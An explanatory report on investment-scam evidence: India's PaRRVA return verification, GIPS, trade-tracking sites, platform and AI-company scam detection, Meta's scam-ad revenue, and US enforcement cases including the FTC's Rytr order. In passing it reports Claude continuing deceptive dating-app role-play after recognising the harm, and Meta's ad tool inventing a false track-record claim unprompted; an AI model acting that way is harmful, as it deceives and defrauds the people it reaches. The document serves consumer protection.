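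Outlook Money's *Sebi Extends PaRRVA Enrolment Date For Investment Advisors, Research Analysts* (2026) says that the agency uses standard formulas to calculate returns, risk and the largest fall from a peak. Standard formulas prevent another old trick, presenting a brief success as an annual rate. A portfolio that gains 5% in one month would gain about 80% in a year if it did so every month, and an advertisement might mention only the 80%.

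SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (“PaRRVA”)* (2026) lets enrolled advisers show clients certified results from before the agency began work, but only until 3 May 2028. Until then, investors will see these results alongside PaRRVA-verified ones, and only the verified ones come with the exchange's calculation.

The April 2026 circular also changed the committee that oversees the system, after CARE and the NSE reported difficulty forming it under the original rules. Independent members must now outnumber those from CARE and the NSE, although the independent members include representatives of the advisers and brokers whose results the agency checks.

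#### Uptake

In October 2026, unnamed sources told Business Standard that enrolment was about 360, including more than 250 research analysts (roughly 11% of those registered in India) and about 110 investment advisers (roughly 10%). Only four of the country's largest brokers and no providers of trading algorithms had joined. SEBI had been encouraging brokers to take part.

The deadline for enrolling to keep using older results had passed by then. SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026) moved it from 3 August to 3 September after requests from the industry and the agency. Advisers who do not advertise past results need not enrol, so 360 does not measure how many firms are breaking the rules.

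Cost is one likely reason for the low numbers. A large broker that offers advice pays ₹10 million a year, a little over $100,000, or a charge based on use. Ordinary trading members pay ₹4 million a year, and less if they have few clients. One industry participant told Business Standard that everything about the platform was great "except its cost". Jain had warned that high fees could exclude small advisers, who are most exposed to competition from unregistered influencers. Pankaj Prasade, who heads the service at CARE, however, called enrolment "robust".

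NISM advises investors in a post to treat an adviser's failure to enrol as a negative signal, but about nine in ten registered advisers have not enrolled, so this would cast suspicion on many honest ones. An adviser who advertises past returns but cannot point to a page on CARE's site is a stronger warning sign. The typical WhatsApp "professor" falls into this group, since they usually have no registration and SEBI's advertising rules do not restrain them.

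#### Chasing the highest verified figure

Accurate figures can still mislead investors. Jain notes that many investors give too much weight to recent returns, and expects some to scan the site for the highest verified percentage. By the formula above, if 360 advisers had no skill and made independent recommendations, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio of nearly 3 after one year. In practice their recommendations would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but an investor who picks the top adviser is still choosing a winner after seeing the results.

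Jain suggests showing each adviser's largest fall from a peak beside the best return, and plotting all advisers in the same category on one chart. The chart would help with the selection problem because readers could see how many advisers the top one had beaten and whether the whole group had risen with the market.

### GIPS and investment firms

Firms that manage money for pension funds and other large investors have an older system. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are voluntary rules from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Jain reports that more than 1,700 firms worldwide claim to follow them, but only a few of those firms are in India.

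To address selective disclosure, GIPS requires a firm to place every fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion in at least one "composite", a group of accounts with the same strategy, and to report the results of the whole group. Closed accounts stay in the composite's history. If a composite holds ten accounts of equal size, nine of which gained 2% while one gained 30%, the firm reports 4.8%. Rimar's pitch decks, by contrast, apparently presented the returns of a single account as those of the firm's clients.

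GIPS also works with actual portfolios, so it provides evidence of real trading that timestamped forecasts and PaRRVA's figures do not. But a firm can claim compliance without hiring anyone to check. A verifier tests whether the firm's policies for building composites and calculating returns follow the rules, and whether the firm applies those policies. Verification does not guarantee that any particular performance report is accurate. The firm has to pay for a separate examination of the composite concerned to get that assurance.

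Some firms have falsely claimed GIPS compliance. In 2013 the SEC accused ZPR Investment Management, a small Florida adviser, of claiming compliance in magazine advertisements that left out returns the standards required. A federal appeals court largely upheld the case in 2017.

The rules also apply only within a firm, so a manager who closes a failed firm and opens another does not have to include the old firm's losses in the new one's record. An investor can look up the manager's earlier employers and companies in the public registers, but will find nothing if the manager used an invented name.

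### Services that read the account

Private traders can connect their accounts to a website that publishes their results. Myfxbook, one of the best known, is popular with currency traders, many of whom use the trading program MetaTrader. MetaTrader allows a second password that can be used to view an account but not to trade. The trader gives that password to the website, which copies the trades and balances directly from the broker's system. The published page is much better evidence than a screenshot in a chat group, because an edited screenshot would not match it.

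The site confirms the history of one account. That may be a practice account, which the site labels, but a cropped picture can hide the label. The account may also be tiny. A trader who turns $200 into $800 has made 300%, perhaps by taking risks that few people would take with their savings. Traders can also keep accounts that lost money private or never connect them to the site.

The Baltimore stockbroker scheme also works with real money. Suppose a trader has two accounts of $1,000 and makes opposite bets on a currency. If one gains 50%, the other loses 50%, and the trader still has $2,000, minus trading costs. With eight accounts and three rounds of bets, one account wins every round and grows to $3,375, a gain of about 238%, while the total stays near $8,000. Every trade in the winning account took place, and the broker would confirm each of them. Only a list of all the trader's accounts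 would reveal the other seven.

A genuine record from a trader's only account can hide a great risk. A trader might bet $1 on an even chance, double the bet after each loss and stop after a win. With $1,023, the trader can cover ten losses in a row, and each run of bets makes $1 unless all ten lose, which happens once in 1,024 runs. After 200 runs, the trader has an 82% chance of a gain of about 20% with no losing run, and an 18% chance of having lost almost everything. Customers who see only the surviving accounts will think the method is safe. A long history helps reveal the risk. So does a chart that includes losses on open trades, because traders who use this method often delay closing their losing positions.

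Like the tools that prove what a broker's website displayed, these services also depend on the broker being genuine.

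## Detection by AI companies, social networks and review sites

Signatures, registers and verified records help only the investors who look for them. Scammers depend on AI companies' tools to write their messages, on social networks to find customers and on review sites to display their reviews. These companies can stop a scam before an investor has to judge any proof, although each sees only part of the scam.

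### What each company can see

An AI provider can see what its users type and what the model returns, which sometimes reveals how a scam is run. OpenAI found a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, using ChatGPT to write fraudulent material and to allocate desks and dormitory places. Another network, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. The service displayed AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on bonuses and prizes. The network also used ChatGPT to compile reports listing each victim, the staff assigned and the sum the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. Police would normally have to seize a computer to find such reports. But OpenAI could not see the bank transfers, so it could not confirm what anyone had lost.

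Social networks have more information about how scammers reach people, including when an account was opened, which other accounts are connected to it and which adverts its owner buys. But they may be unable to read the sales pitch. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, so its owner, Meta, has to find sham investment clubs through account behaviour and members' reports. In a staged group, the target may be the only member with a reason to report it.

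Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes a partial solution on Messenger. When a conversation with a new contact resembles a common scam, the user sees a warning and can share recent messages for an AI review.

A review site can see how many reviews an account has posted, how quickly, and about which firms, but it usually cannot see the sale itself.

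Even a company that can read every message may not recognise a scam. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used the company's model, Claude, to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the charges nor the deception. In a few sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

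The studio was not selling investments, but a staged investor group would be hard to detect for the same reason. A novelist or an advertising agency could also ask for a cheerful message in the voice of someone who has just made money. The provider has to look at the whole account to notice that one customer is writing as dozens of investors.

### Why companies share leads

After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network that made fake trading screens. A lead can give an AI company something to search for in its own records, such as a phone number, a web address or a sentence from a scam message. OpenAI then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

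OpenAI learned of the six-account WhatsApp conversation because the scammers happened to text one of its investigators. Otherwise, it might have seen only a request to translate some dialogue, with no sign of how the scammers used it.

Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, for instance to edit profile pictures. It also told Apple and Google, because the studio had built the apps to behave differently during app-store review.

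At a United Nations fraud summit in Vienna in March 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies signed a voluntary accord against online scams. Cooperation with the police can also lead to arrests. In one joint operation, Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres and the Thai police made 21 arrests.

### What a ban achieves

A banned scammer loses access to an account, and perhaps to the translation tool they were using in several ongoing conversations. The ban does not affect the scammer's website, phone numbers, bank accounts or existing chat groups. According to OpenAI, large scam centres very often try to start again and change some of their habits to avoid detection.

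Banned users can also turn to other models or to resellers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the people it banned were increasingly using several AI models. The dating-app studio bought access to Claude through resellers that rotated accounts, so Anthropic had to ban many throwaway accounts as well as those of the studio's staff. Other models run on the user's own computer, where no company can ban anyone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures for how many banned scammers return or how soon, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical ban disrupts a scam centre for an hour or a month.

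Other AI companies have reported similar abuse. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot and an AI-powered service for making synthetic identities. Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that fraudsters could use AI to set up a fake online shop with invented customer reviews in minutes. By its own estimate, the company had stopped about $4 billion of attempted fraud in a year, a total that covers many kinds of fraud.

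#### The three-to-one estimate

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. In every scam operation it described in October 2025, it also found people whom ChatGPT had correctly warned. In one test, an OpenAI investigator gave ChatGPT a screenshot of a text message from scammers posing as TikTok recruiters, and ChatGPT identified it as a scam.

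OpenAI's ratio compares how often people use ChatGPT to identify or avoid scams with how often scammers use it, but the company does not explain how it counted either. It says people use ChatGPT to identify or avoid scams millions of times a month. If the ratio is at most three to one, scammers must be using ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI can count only the scam uses it recognises, so any it missed would make the true ratio lower.

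The two kinds of use also differ in how many people each use affects. A person who asks about a suspicious message protects one household, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people. But a scammer may also need hundreds of translations to deceive a single victim.

### Checking who buys an advert

OpenAI's evidence suggests that scammers depend more on adverts than on AI-written text. In the Date Bait case, OpenAI concluded that targeted social media adverts appeared to be a main source of engagement. The Morocoin clubs also allegedly recruited members through adverts, some with deepfakes of well-known professionals.

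#### Matching faces

Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams* describes one defence against such deepfakes. When Meta suspects that an advert is a scam and that it shows a public figure, facial recognition software compares the face with the pictures on public figures' Facebook and Instagram profiles. The advertising news site PPC Land reports that, according to Meta's own figures, this more than doubled the number of scam adverts that Meta detected and removed in tests.

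The comparison can help only if something else about the advert has already looked suspicious and the face matches a known one. It would miss generated faces for the invented experts and customers in most of the cases above, because those people don't exist. A real adviser who is little known outside the profession may also be missing from the list.

#### Verifying advertisers

Platforms can verify advertisers without analysing the images in their adverts. They ask the buyer for proof of identity and, for financial adverts, can also ask for a licence. Since September 2021, Google has required most advertisers of financial services in the UK to show that the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator, has authorised them. It later extended similar rules to other countries.

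Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta instead reports the share of its advertising revenue that comes from verified advertisers, which was 70% in March 2026. It aims for 90% by the end of the year. When the cybersecurity news site The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a risk-based approach and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. But a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue would be about $16 billion, which could include a great deal of revenue from other kinds of advertisers.

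Verifying advertisers shows who is paying for an ad but doesn't establish that the offer is honest, and scammers can forge the documents. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertisers found that some used AI tools to generate fake documents in case Meta asked for them. Platforms also have to check licences carefully. A platform that checked only whether a firm appeared on the SEC's website could have accepted any of the 38 supposed advisers whose filings the SEC calls false.

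In February 2026 Meta also sued scam advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, most of them over adverts that misused celebrities' images. It sent warning letters to eight marketing consultants who had advertised ways around its checks. PPC Land reports that all eight had been official Meta business partners.

### Meta's income from scam adverts

Platforms earn money from scam adverts until they remove them. The most detailed evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in a series of articles in late 2025 (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

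Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", that the true share was lower because the estimate counted many legitimate adverts, and that the documents gave a selective picture. He did not give a corrected figure. The estimate is often misquoted. In Senate testimony, Winters described it as money from "known scam ads alone", although it also covered illegal gambling and other banned products. Winters's organisation, the Consumer Federation of America, is suing Meta over scam adverts.

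#### The 95% threshold

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their adverts, which it called a "penalty bid". If the software accurately rated 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, banning them all would remove 900 scammers and 100 honest businesses. Under the reported policy, all 1,000 could keep advertising at a higher price.

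Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that scam reports and overall advertising revenue both fell at least slightly in tests. The policy may well have reduced the number of scam adverts, but Meta also earned more from each one that still ran. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistakes but exposes the people who see the adverts to more scams. Checking a suspicious advertiser's identity before its next advert runs would be a middle course between banning it and charging it more.

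The documents also describe a limit on how much revenue the team that vetted advertisers could cost the company in the first half of 2025. The limit was 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone denied it was a hard limit.

#### Two tests of enforcement

Meta's experience in China suggests it could detect more of these adverts when it tried. In 2024 it found that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

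The journalist Jeff Horwitz also tested the system by placing adverts that offered a 10% weekly return, enough to turn $1,000 into about $142,000 in a year. Horwitz bought access through agencies for $30 or less each and told them that the adverts broke Meta's rules, but none objected. The adverts ran for a week, reached more than 20,000 people and brought more than three dozen enquiries, which Horwitz answered by explaining the test.

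Meta's own AI tool offered to improve the campaign and produced ten variants, some with AI-generated people. One promised a steady weekly income from "our proven system". No such system existed, so the tool had made a false claim about a track record, although nobody had asked for one. Horwitz declined to use the variants. This was one small test through agencies with special privileges, so it doesn't show how often such adverts get through for other buyers.

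#### The lawsuits

Several governments and users have sued Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, citing the Reuters reports, and Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations. The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026 on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C. Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026) reports that in October Rhode Island accused the company of helping to create scam adverts as well as profiting from them. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) covers another new case, brought by three people who say they lost money to crypto schemes advertised on Facebook and Instagram.

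A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action claiming that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment schemes, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The judge held that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, which does not settle whether the tools helped the scammers.

In a separate case, two financial professionals sued Meta because scammers had impersonated them in adverts. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling". In another suit, users told an appeals court that Meta has the means to keep scammers off Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's response that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible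 task" of shielding users from all misleading content.

### What removal figures leave out

Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres. Google reported in April 2025 that it had blocked or removed 5.1 billion adverts of all kinds in 2024. It also suspended more than 700,000 advertisers over scams that impersonated public figures, after which reports of such adverts fell by 90%.

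A count of removals does not show how many scam adverts a company missed. The 92% applies only to the adverts that Meta removed, so it would be the same if another 159 million had run undetected. Subtracting Meta's removals from the 15 billion scam adverts a day in its internal estimate would not give the number missed either, because that estimate counts each time someone saw a scam advert.

A fall in user reports is better evidence, since reports partly reflect what people still see. Stone told Reuters that such reports had fallen by more than half. But people also stop reporting when nothing happens. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. According to the internal documents, when Japanese regulators were judging Meta by searching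 its public library of adverts, staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone said that this was not misleading, because it removed the adverts from Meta's platforms too. But it also left a smaller share of scams in the regulators' sample than in Meta's other adverts.

Measurements that start with victims avoid these problems. A British regulator, for example, found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. Independent researchers can also place harmless test adverts, as Horwitz did, but in large enough numbers to calculate a failure rate.

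### How review sites filter

A review site can judge a review by its wording or by the behaviour of the account that posted it. Wording is becoming less useful, because neither people nor language models could recognise generated reviews in Meng and colleagues' experiment.

In 2013, Arjun Mukherjee and colleagues compared text and account behaviour as evidence of fake reviews, using reviews that Yelp had filtered out. A program that read only the text agreed with Yelp about 68% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A program that used behaviour, such as how many reviews an account posted in a day, agreed about 86% of the time. The researchers had to treat Yelp's decisions as correct, so the results may reveal more about how Yelp's filter worked than about which reviews were fake.

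Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues avoided that problem in 2022 by finding sellers who bought reviews in Facebook groups and identifying about 1,500 of their products on Amazon. These sellers often hired the same reviewers, and this pattern identified them more reliably than the text of the reviews did. A language model can write each review in a different style, but it can't give a new account years of ordinary purchases. The study also shows that Amazon needs Facebook's help, because sellers and reviewers made their deals there. Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 such groups in July 2022.

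Fake investors are much harder to detect from their behaviour. Many of the reviews in the Wilders campaign appeared on the scammers' own websites or on free blogs, where readers don't expect a reviewer to have a history of earlier reviews. Review sites such as Trustpilot cannot examine praise posted in a WhatsApp group.

#### The sites' own figures

Trustpilot, which publishes reviews of companies, received about 61 million reviews in 2024 and removed 4.5 million as fake, or 7.4%. Software caught about 90% of those. Amazon said it had blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews that year, and Google said it had blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews from its maps for breaking its rules.

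Trustpilot removed 3.3 million reviews in 2023, about 6% of the total. The increase since then could mean that more people were posting fakes, that its detection software had improved, or that the software was making more mistakes.

A site could estimate how many fakes it misses by investigating a random sample of the reviews it left online. If Trustpilot had checked 1,000 of its remaining 56.5 million reviews and found 20 fakes, that would suggest about 1.1 million fakes were still on the site and that it had caught about 80% of the total. Checkers could not rely on the text, so they would have to ask reviewers for proof that they had been customers. They would also need to check a sample of the removed reviews, because a filter that deletes honest complaints helps a dishonest firm as much as one that leaves fake praise online.

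### Legal duties

Governments have begun to require platforms to act on scam adverts, but few of the strongest rules were in force by late 2026.

#### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan went furthest. It passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify advertisers of financial products, then extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta's staff understood the fine to be $180,000 for each unverified scam advert and calculated that the total would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan. Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says scam adverts about investments have since fallen by 96%, but the government also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting site, so not all of the fall can be attributed to verification. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which also requires verification, verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29%.

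Some of the benefit came from moving harm to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the adverts more often elsewhere, and the harm moved with them, according to one internal document. National rules can therefore protect investors in one country while increasing scams in others.

#### The European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms that learn of illegal content must act promptly or risk losing their protection from liability. The largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission has formally asked Meta how it manages scam adverts, and a spokesman told Reuters there were "doubts about compliance".

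A new payments law would go further. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that a platform that knowingly leaves fraudulent content online would have to repay banks that had compensated the victims. Advertisers of financial services would also have to show the largest platforms that they have permission to operate. Because of a long transition period, these duties could not apply before 2027.

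Liability for users' scam losses could strengthen the financial case for verifying advertisers. One internal Meta analysis estimated that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. Verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost roughly $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue.

#### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with fraud in users' posts since March 2025. Its separate duties on paid adverts apply only to the largest services and depend on a register and a code of practice from the communications regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom had scheduled the register for July 2026, with the code to follow, so enforcement would start in 2027 at the earliest. The government published a new fraud strategy in March 2026, but critics told The Record that it placed no substantial new obligations on the companies best able to stop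 scams.

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines of up to A$50 million. Banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms are to be the first industries covered, but an industry's duties begin only once the government designates it, and detailed codes come later. The government began consulting on the designations and codes in November 2025, with a staged timetable that runs into 2027.

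Elsewhere, platforms have sometimes avoided binding rules. In Hong Kong, Meta and Google signed a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording contained no new commitments and that regulators had relaxed a requirement to verify financial advertisers. Google said it joined voluntarily because the charter would benefit its customers.

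## Enforcement and legal liability

Platforms' duties are new and mostly not yet in force, but the laws that apply to sellers of fraudulent investments are decades old. A seller can break those laws with a false track record, audit or testimonial, whether they typed it, edited a genuine file or used a generative model.

### Securities fraud

In the United States, the SEC relies mainly on two provisions. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans fraud in the offer or sale of a security. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, bans fraud in connection with buying or selling one. In a typical case under either, the SEC must show a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. Under Rule 10b-5, it must also show that the seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that carelessness is enough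 for two of the three parts of section 17(a).

An investor who sues privately under Rule 10b-5 has to prove that they believed the statement and lost money, but the SEC does not have to prove either.

Who or what drafted a statement matters little. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The court compared this to a speech, for which the speaker is responsible even if a speechwriter wrote it. By that reasoning, Fuller was the maker of the auditor's letter he allegedly wrote with ChatGPT.

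Fuller sent that letter after his investors had paid, but courts have often treated later reassurances as part of the fraud in the original sale when the seller meant them to stop investors asking for their money back. The SEC took this approach when it announced its charges, accusing Fuller of having "lulled" investors with fake statements and letters.

AI matters in these cases mainly when the seller lies about it. To win an AI-washing case, the SEC has to show that the advertised trading bot did not work as described, regardless of how the seller made the brochure. In April 2026 the SEC (2026) sued a man named Nambiar in a California federal court, alleging that he gave investors false account statements, charts and spreadsheet excerpts in a Ponzi-like scheme. The charge would be the same if he had made them all with AI.

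These provisions apply only to securities. A scam that shows customers a false balance in bitcoin or foreign currency, and sells nothing else, may fall outside them. Federal prosecutors can still charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison and does not require a security.

### False filings and advisers' advertisements

Section 204 of the Investment Advisers Act lets the SEC require advisers to keep records and file reports, including Form ADV. Section 207 makes it illegal to wilfully include an untrue statement of an important fact in those reports. The SEC can bring such a case without identifying a victim, so it could sue the 38 supposed advisers without saying how much anyone had lost.

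In Robare Group v. SEC (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that a careless mistake does not violate section 207 of the Investment Advisers Act. A firm that named an auditor not listed in any registry would find it hard to argue that it had only been careless.

According to Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Claims Large Scale Abuse in Investor Adviser Filings*, the SEC wants the court to fine the 38 entities and bar them from filing as exempt reporting advisers again. The article also reports minimum investments of $5,000 to $50,000, which suggests that at least some of the firms were soliciting money as well as filing forms.

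The SEC's marketing rule covers investment advisers' advertisements. Since November 2022 it has allowed testimonials, which the SEC had largely banned for six decades, if the adviser discloses whether the person is a client and whether the adviser paid for the endorsement. An adviser who shows returns before fees must also show them after fees. Most advertised track records must cover one, five and ten years, or the portfolio's whole life if it is shorter. Advisers must also be able to support every important factual claim if the SEC asks. A synthetic testimonial would fail that requirement because no real client gave it.

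In its first case under the rule, in August 2023, the SEC accused the adviser Titan Global Capital Management of advertising annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a crypto strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's returns in its first three weeks would continue for a year, and a gain of about 21% in three weeks is enough to produce that figure. Titan agreed to pay more than $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. The advertised number came from a real but very short record, so the case did not depend on a forged document.

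The marketing rule applies only to advisers who have registered with the SEC or should have. It works well against firms like Titan, which could lose their licence. The "professor" who runs a WhatsApp club may well need to register too, but someone who ignores that requirement is unlikely to make the disclosures the rule requires.

### The Consumer Review Rule

The FTC can act against fake testimonials for almost any product. They were already illegal under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, but the agency could rarely seek a fine for a first offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main method of recovering consumers' money in court. The Consumer Review Rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024, made up for some of these limits by allowing civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation when a business knew, or should have known,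 that its conduct broke the rule.

The rule bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what the reviewer experienced. This includes AI-generated ones, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The rule also covers false testimonials from well-known people, so a deepfake of a famous investor could violate it. A business may not present a review site it controls as independent, as the operators of the Wilders campaign appear to have done with their "brutal truth" reviews.

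#### From warnings to cases

The FTC was slow to use the rule at first. On 22 December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies, based on consumer complaints and information from the companies. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the rule, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) points out. The FTC has not named the recipients, according to Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars*.

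In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of violating the rule. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on the company's website, and that customers received free or discounted products for leaving five stars. It also alleged that bots with fake profiles posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The rule applied to the fake reviews because they allegedly stayed up until at least November 2024, a few weeks after it took effect.

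TruHeight settled for a $4 million judgment, but the FTC required it to pay only $750,000 because it could not afford the rest. If a court had counted 3,000 fake reviews as separate violations, the maximum penalty would have been about $159 million.

On 11 May 2026 the Justice Department, acting on an FTC referral, and Illinois sued Premium Home Service. The law blog Inside Privacy describes a supposed home repair business that allegedly employed no technicians. It created listings with a local address and phone number for each area, and overseas staff answered the calls. Its owner, employees and their relatives allegedly wrote glowing reviews, illustrated them with pictures of real people and bought more reviews from others. The government is seeking civil penalties under the rule, and Minnesota filed a similar case.

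Fake testimonials also appear in later cases, though they are not always the basis of the charge. In October 2026 the FTC sued Dmitry Belkin and 12 businesses, including Digital Forensics Corp., which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The FTC (2026) announced that a court had temporarily halted the operation. Johnson (2026) reports in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* that the companies allegedly took in at least $60 million, fabricated chat transcripts to convince customers that their blackmailers had gone away, and hired Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs. They also allegedly sent unhappy customers to a fake Better Business Bureau website that Belkin controlled. Johnson's account of the charges mentions the FTC Act and the law on telemarketing, but not the review rule. Belkin and his lawyer did not respond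 to Johnson's requests for comment.

In November the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. The agreement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. Because the payment covers all the allegations, it does not show how much fake reviews alone cost a company.

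None of these cases involved investments. They show that sellers can still get people to write or post fake testimonials. Only the comments on TruHeight's pages came from software, which the FTC did not describe as a generative model.

### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

The Consumer Review Rule targets businesses that create or use fake reviews. In its case against Rytr, the FTC argued that a company should also be liable for selling a tool that writes them, but the agency has since reversed itself.

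Rytr sells an AI writing service with more than 40 uses, such as emails and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review", which generated a review after a user typed a few words and chose a tone. The FTC alleged in its 2024 complaint that the tool generated reviews with specific details that users had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool generated a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

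The complaint also cited Rytr's own records, which showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another had generated more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, about 1,265 a day. Unlimited use cost $29 a month, so the handbag and watch reviews cost that subscriber less than a tenth of a cent each.

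#### The case for a ban

The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a long-standing theory under which a supplier can be liable for what it provides to a deceiver. It also argued that the service was unfair because it was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not avoid and that no benefit outweighed. In the FTC's view, the service had almost no legitimate use.

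The FTC announced its case against Rytr in September 2024, after the commissioners voted three to two in favor. Rytr settled, and the final order in December banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr could keep its other writing tools.

#### The case against it

A year later the two remaining commissioners cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. One was Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case in 2024 and now chaired the agency. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. It also argues that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation.

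The commissioners identified three situations in which courts or the agency had held suppliers responsible for a customer's deception: the supplier provided deceptive marketing material itself, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to deceive. They found that the complaint fit none of these. It did not allege that anyone had published a review generated by Rytr, or that Rytr knew of any such use. They also saw an honest use for the tool in writing a first draft for a real customer to edit.

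On unfairness, the commissioners found no evidence of harm to consumers and noted that almost all tools have legal and illegal uses. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that, under this theory, the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters would be equally liable.

#### Which argument is stronger

The lack of evidence that Rytr's customers published the reviews they generated is a serious weakness in the FTC's case, because an unpublished review deceives nobody. The FTC had access to records of what customers generated, so it could have searched Google and Yelp for some of the garage-door and moving-company reviews. Even a few dozen matches would have provided evidence for a plausible suspicion.

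The comparison with pencils is less convincing. A pencil maker never learns what its customers write, while Rytr had records of one customer producing tens of thousands of reviews for counterfeit-style handbags. It is hard to think of an honest reason for that. The tool could offer up to three versions at a time, so some users might have discarded most of the drafts, but 83,000 drafts would still mean more than 27,000 requests. These records could support an argument that Rytr had reason to know about the deception, even without proof that it had looked at them. The 2024 complaint did not make that argument, so the reversal is little guide to how a better-drafted complaint would fare.

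However, the old order would have protected consumers less than its wording suggested, because a subscriber who lost Rytr's review tool could have asked a general-purpose chatbot for the same text. The ban might have usefully discouraged companies from advertising review generators, but it could not have made fake reviews scarce.

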